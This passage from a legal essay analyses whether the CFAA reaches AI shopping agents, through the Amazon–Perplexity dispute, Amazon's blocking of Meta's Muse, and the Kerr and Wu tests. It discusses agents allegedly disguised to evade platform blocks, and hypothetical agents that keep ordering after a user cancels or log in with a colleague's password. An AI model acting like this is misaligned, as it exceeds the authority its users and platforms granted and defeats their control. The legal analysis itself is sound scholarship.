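The August ruling might not apply to either point. An employee who opens Amazon's site to test the software is a person, so the ruling's reasoning about tools wouldn't cover that visit. And if any version of the Assistant sent requests to Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, Perplexity could no longer rely on the fact that won it the appeal.

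Amazon has meanwhile used other means against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. On 20 September it began showing Muse's users a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. LinkedIn's victory over hiQ is a limited guide here because hiQ was itself bound by the agreement it broke.

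Amazon also uses its robots.txt file to tell 99 named programs to stay off the whole site. The file works only if programs obey it, and Muse has no user-agent string that Amazon could list. Amazon still detected and blocked Muse, so a platform can sometimes block an agent that doesn't identify itself. It is less clear how long such a block will last. In the Perplexity case, the two sides dispute whether Perplexity changed the Assistant's label after Amazon first blocked it.

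### Kerr's agency test

Orin Kerr, a law professor, proposed a different test for these cases in his 2016 article *Norms of Computer Trespass*. He argued that someone who uses another person's account has the account holder's authorisation if and only if she is acting as the account holder's legal agent. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), he gives the example of an assistant he asked to collect students' assignments from an email account. While she did that, she had the same rights in the account as he did. He contrasts this with an employee who had a key to his employer's house to feed the pets. A court held that the employee was trespassing when he used the key to enter for another reason.

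The test explains *Nosal* better than the majority did. Nosal's partners used the assistant's password for their own business, not on her behalf, so her permission didn't authorize their access. The wife paying her husband's bill acts for him, so she isn't liable under the test. Kerr argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II* that account holders need this limited power to delegate. If they could admit anyone for any purpose, the computer owner's choice of who gets an account would mean nothing.

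Kerr's test is useful when a user has revoked an agent's authority, because it makes authorisation depend on a relationship the user can end. If a customer tells a shopping service to stop and the service knowingly keeps using her account, it is no longer acting for her, even if her password still works and the shop hasn't objected.

The test is less clear when the platform is the one objecting. Kerr suggested in 2016 that a court could treat Facebook's letter and address block as insufficient, because Facebook hadn't cancelled any user's account. He also acknowledged that a revocation could be broad enough to stop someone from acting even as another user's agent. In his 2026 post, he adds that some shops use accounts mainly to track customers, and it isn't obvious that such an account counts as a gate. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide that about Amazon, whose password-protected accounts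 hold payment details and past orders.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment objects that Kerr's test could outlaw useful services. A legal agent must be loyal, and many websites that act for users also profit from those users' data. If profiting this way counts as disloyal, the service loses its authorisation and may be committing a crime.

### Wu's presumption

Wu, writing after the August ruling, starts from the same principles but is more permissive toward providers. In Wu's view, if an agent follows its user's directions, courts should presume that its provider has the user's authorisation, wherever the agent's servers are. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own aims. The provider could therefore process a customer's data to complete her order, but not use her login to gather data for an unrelated project.

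He gives three reasons:

- **Delegation.** An account holder can ordinarily act through others, within the limits of the task she gives them.
- **Choice of tool.** Under *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about how to use a system doesn't make entry unauthorised, and Wu sees a ban on AI agents as a rule of that kind.
- **Fair notice.** People should be able to know in advance whether something is a crime, and a shopper can't see which machine her agent runs on.

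Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 case under California's law. Rimini downloaded support files for Oracle's customers with automated tools, which Oracle's terms forbade. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method didn't make the downloading unlawful when the customers had a right to the files.

The main objection is that a platform could no longer use the CFAA to shut out an agent while its user's account stayed valid. Suppose a shop discovers that an agent's provider stores customers' passwords carelessly. The shop writes to the provider, which ignores the letter because the agent still makes every purchase on a customer's behalf. Under Wu's approach, the shop would have only contract claims, technical blocks and the power to close accounts. Closing accounts punishes the customers, and a service faces the same problem when an agent's token names only the user.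 Technical blocks fail if the provider disguises its agent, and Wu argues that Perplexity did not lose the presumption through its alleged disguise, because the disguise only let the agent keep acting for users.

Wu replies that the alternative gives every platform a veto backed by criminal penalties. Amazon could face such vetoes itself, because its "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites. Wu expects platforms to admit agents on negotiated terms, and cites Shopify's checkout for agents and a shared protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. He is probably right that a dispute over shopping software shouldn't lead to prison. But his remedies work best against agents that identify themselves, and his reading of the statute gives providers little reason to make their agents do so.

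Wu's rule also has a gap when the user has withdrawn her authority. An agent that keeps placing a weekly order after the user has cancelled it is no longer doing what she wants, but it isn't serving its provider's aims either. Read literally, the exception doesn't apply, because it covers only a provider pursuing its own ends. The presumption should end when the task does, as authority does under Kerr's test, at least once the provider knows that the user has cancelled the task.

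### Who can end access

The cases give users, employers and platforms different powers:

| Who withdraws permission | Effect under the CFAA | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A user, from a provider that acts for her | The provider loses the user's permission, which *Power Ventures* required | If requests come from her own browser, a court may treat her as the one accessing the site |
| An employer, from someone who used its computers | That person can't return with a colleague's password (*Nosal*) | Someone must access the computers intentionally |
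| A platform, from a provider | The users' consent is no longer enough (*Power Ventures*) | Has no effect if the user is the one accessing the platform (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |
| A platform, from a user, by closing her account | The gate is down for her and for anyone acting through her | She can't use the platform either |

An employer's power covers only its own computers. The company that owns the purchasing agent is only a customer at the supplier's shop, so it is in the same position as the user in the first row. It can tell a host to stop using the company's account, but only the supplier can close that account.

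Suppose the employee who created the purchasing agent keeps a copy on her laptop after she leaves, and tells it to log in to the company's ordering system with a colleague's password. Legally, this is the same situation as in *Nosal*. The company revoked her access and she meant to get in, and it makes no difference that software typed the password.

If the agent keeps running because nobody cancelled its token, the statute is much harder to apply. It requires that a person intentionally access a computer, and the former employee may believe that IT deleted the agent months ago. The company can hardly have accessed its own ordering system without permission. The supplier hasn't refused anyone, and the company's account there is still open. A prosecutor would struggle to name a defendant, and who pays for the gloves is a question of agency law.

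A host that keeps the agent running after the company has told it to stop is a more plausible defendant. A host is itself a company, so the statute's "whoever" can include it, and the notice resembles Facebook's letter to Power. If the host's servers contact the supplier directly, it can't use the traffic argument that protected Perplexity. The company would still have to show that the host accessed the shop intentionally, rather than overlooking a scheduled job, and that losses reached $5,000. Chesney counted the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block Comet, but the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on whether such costs qualify. Either way, an afternoon spent tracing one unwanted order would fall well short of $5,000.
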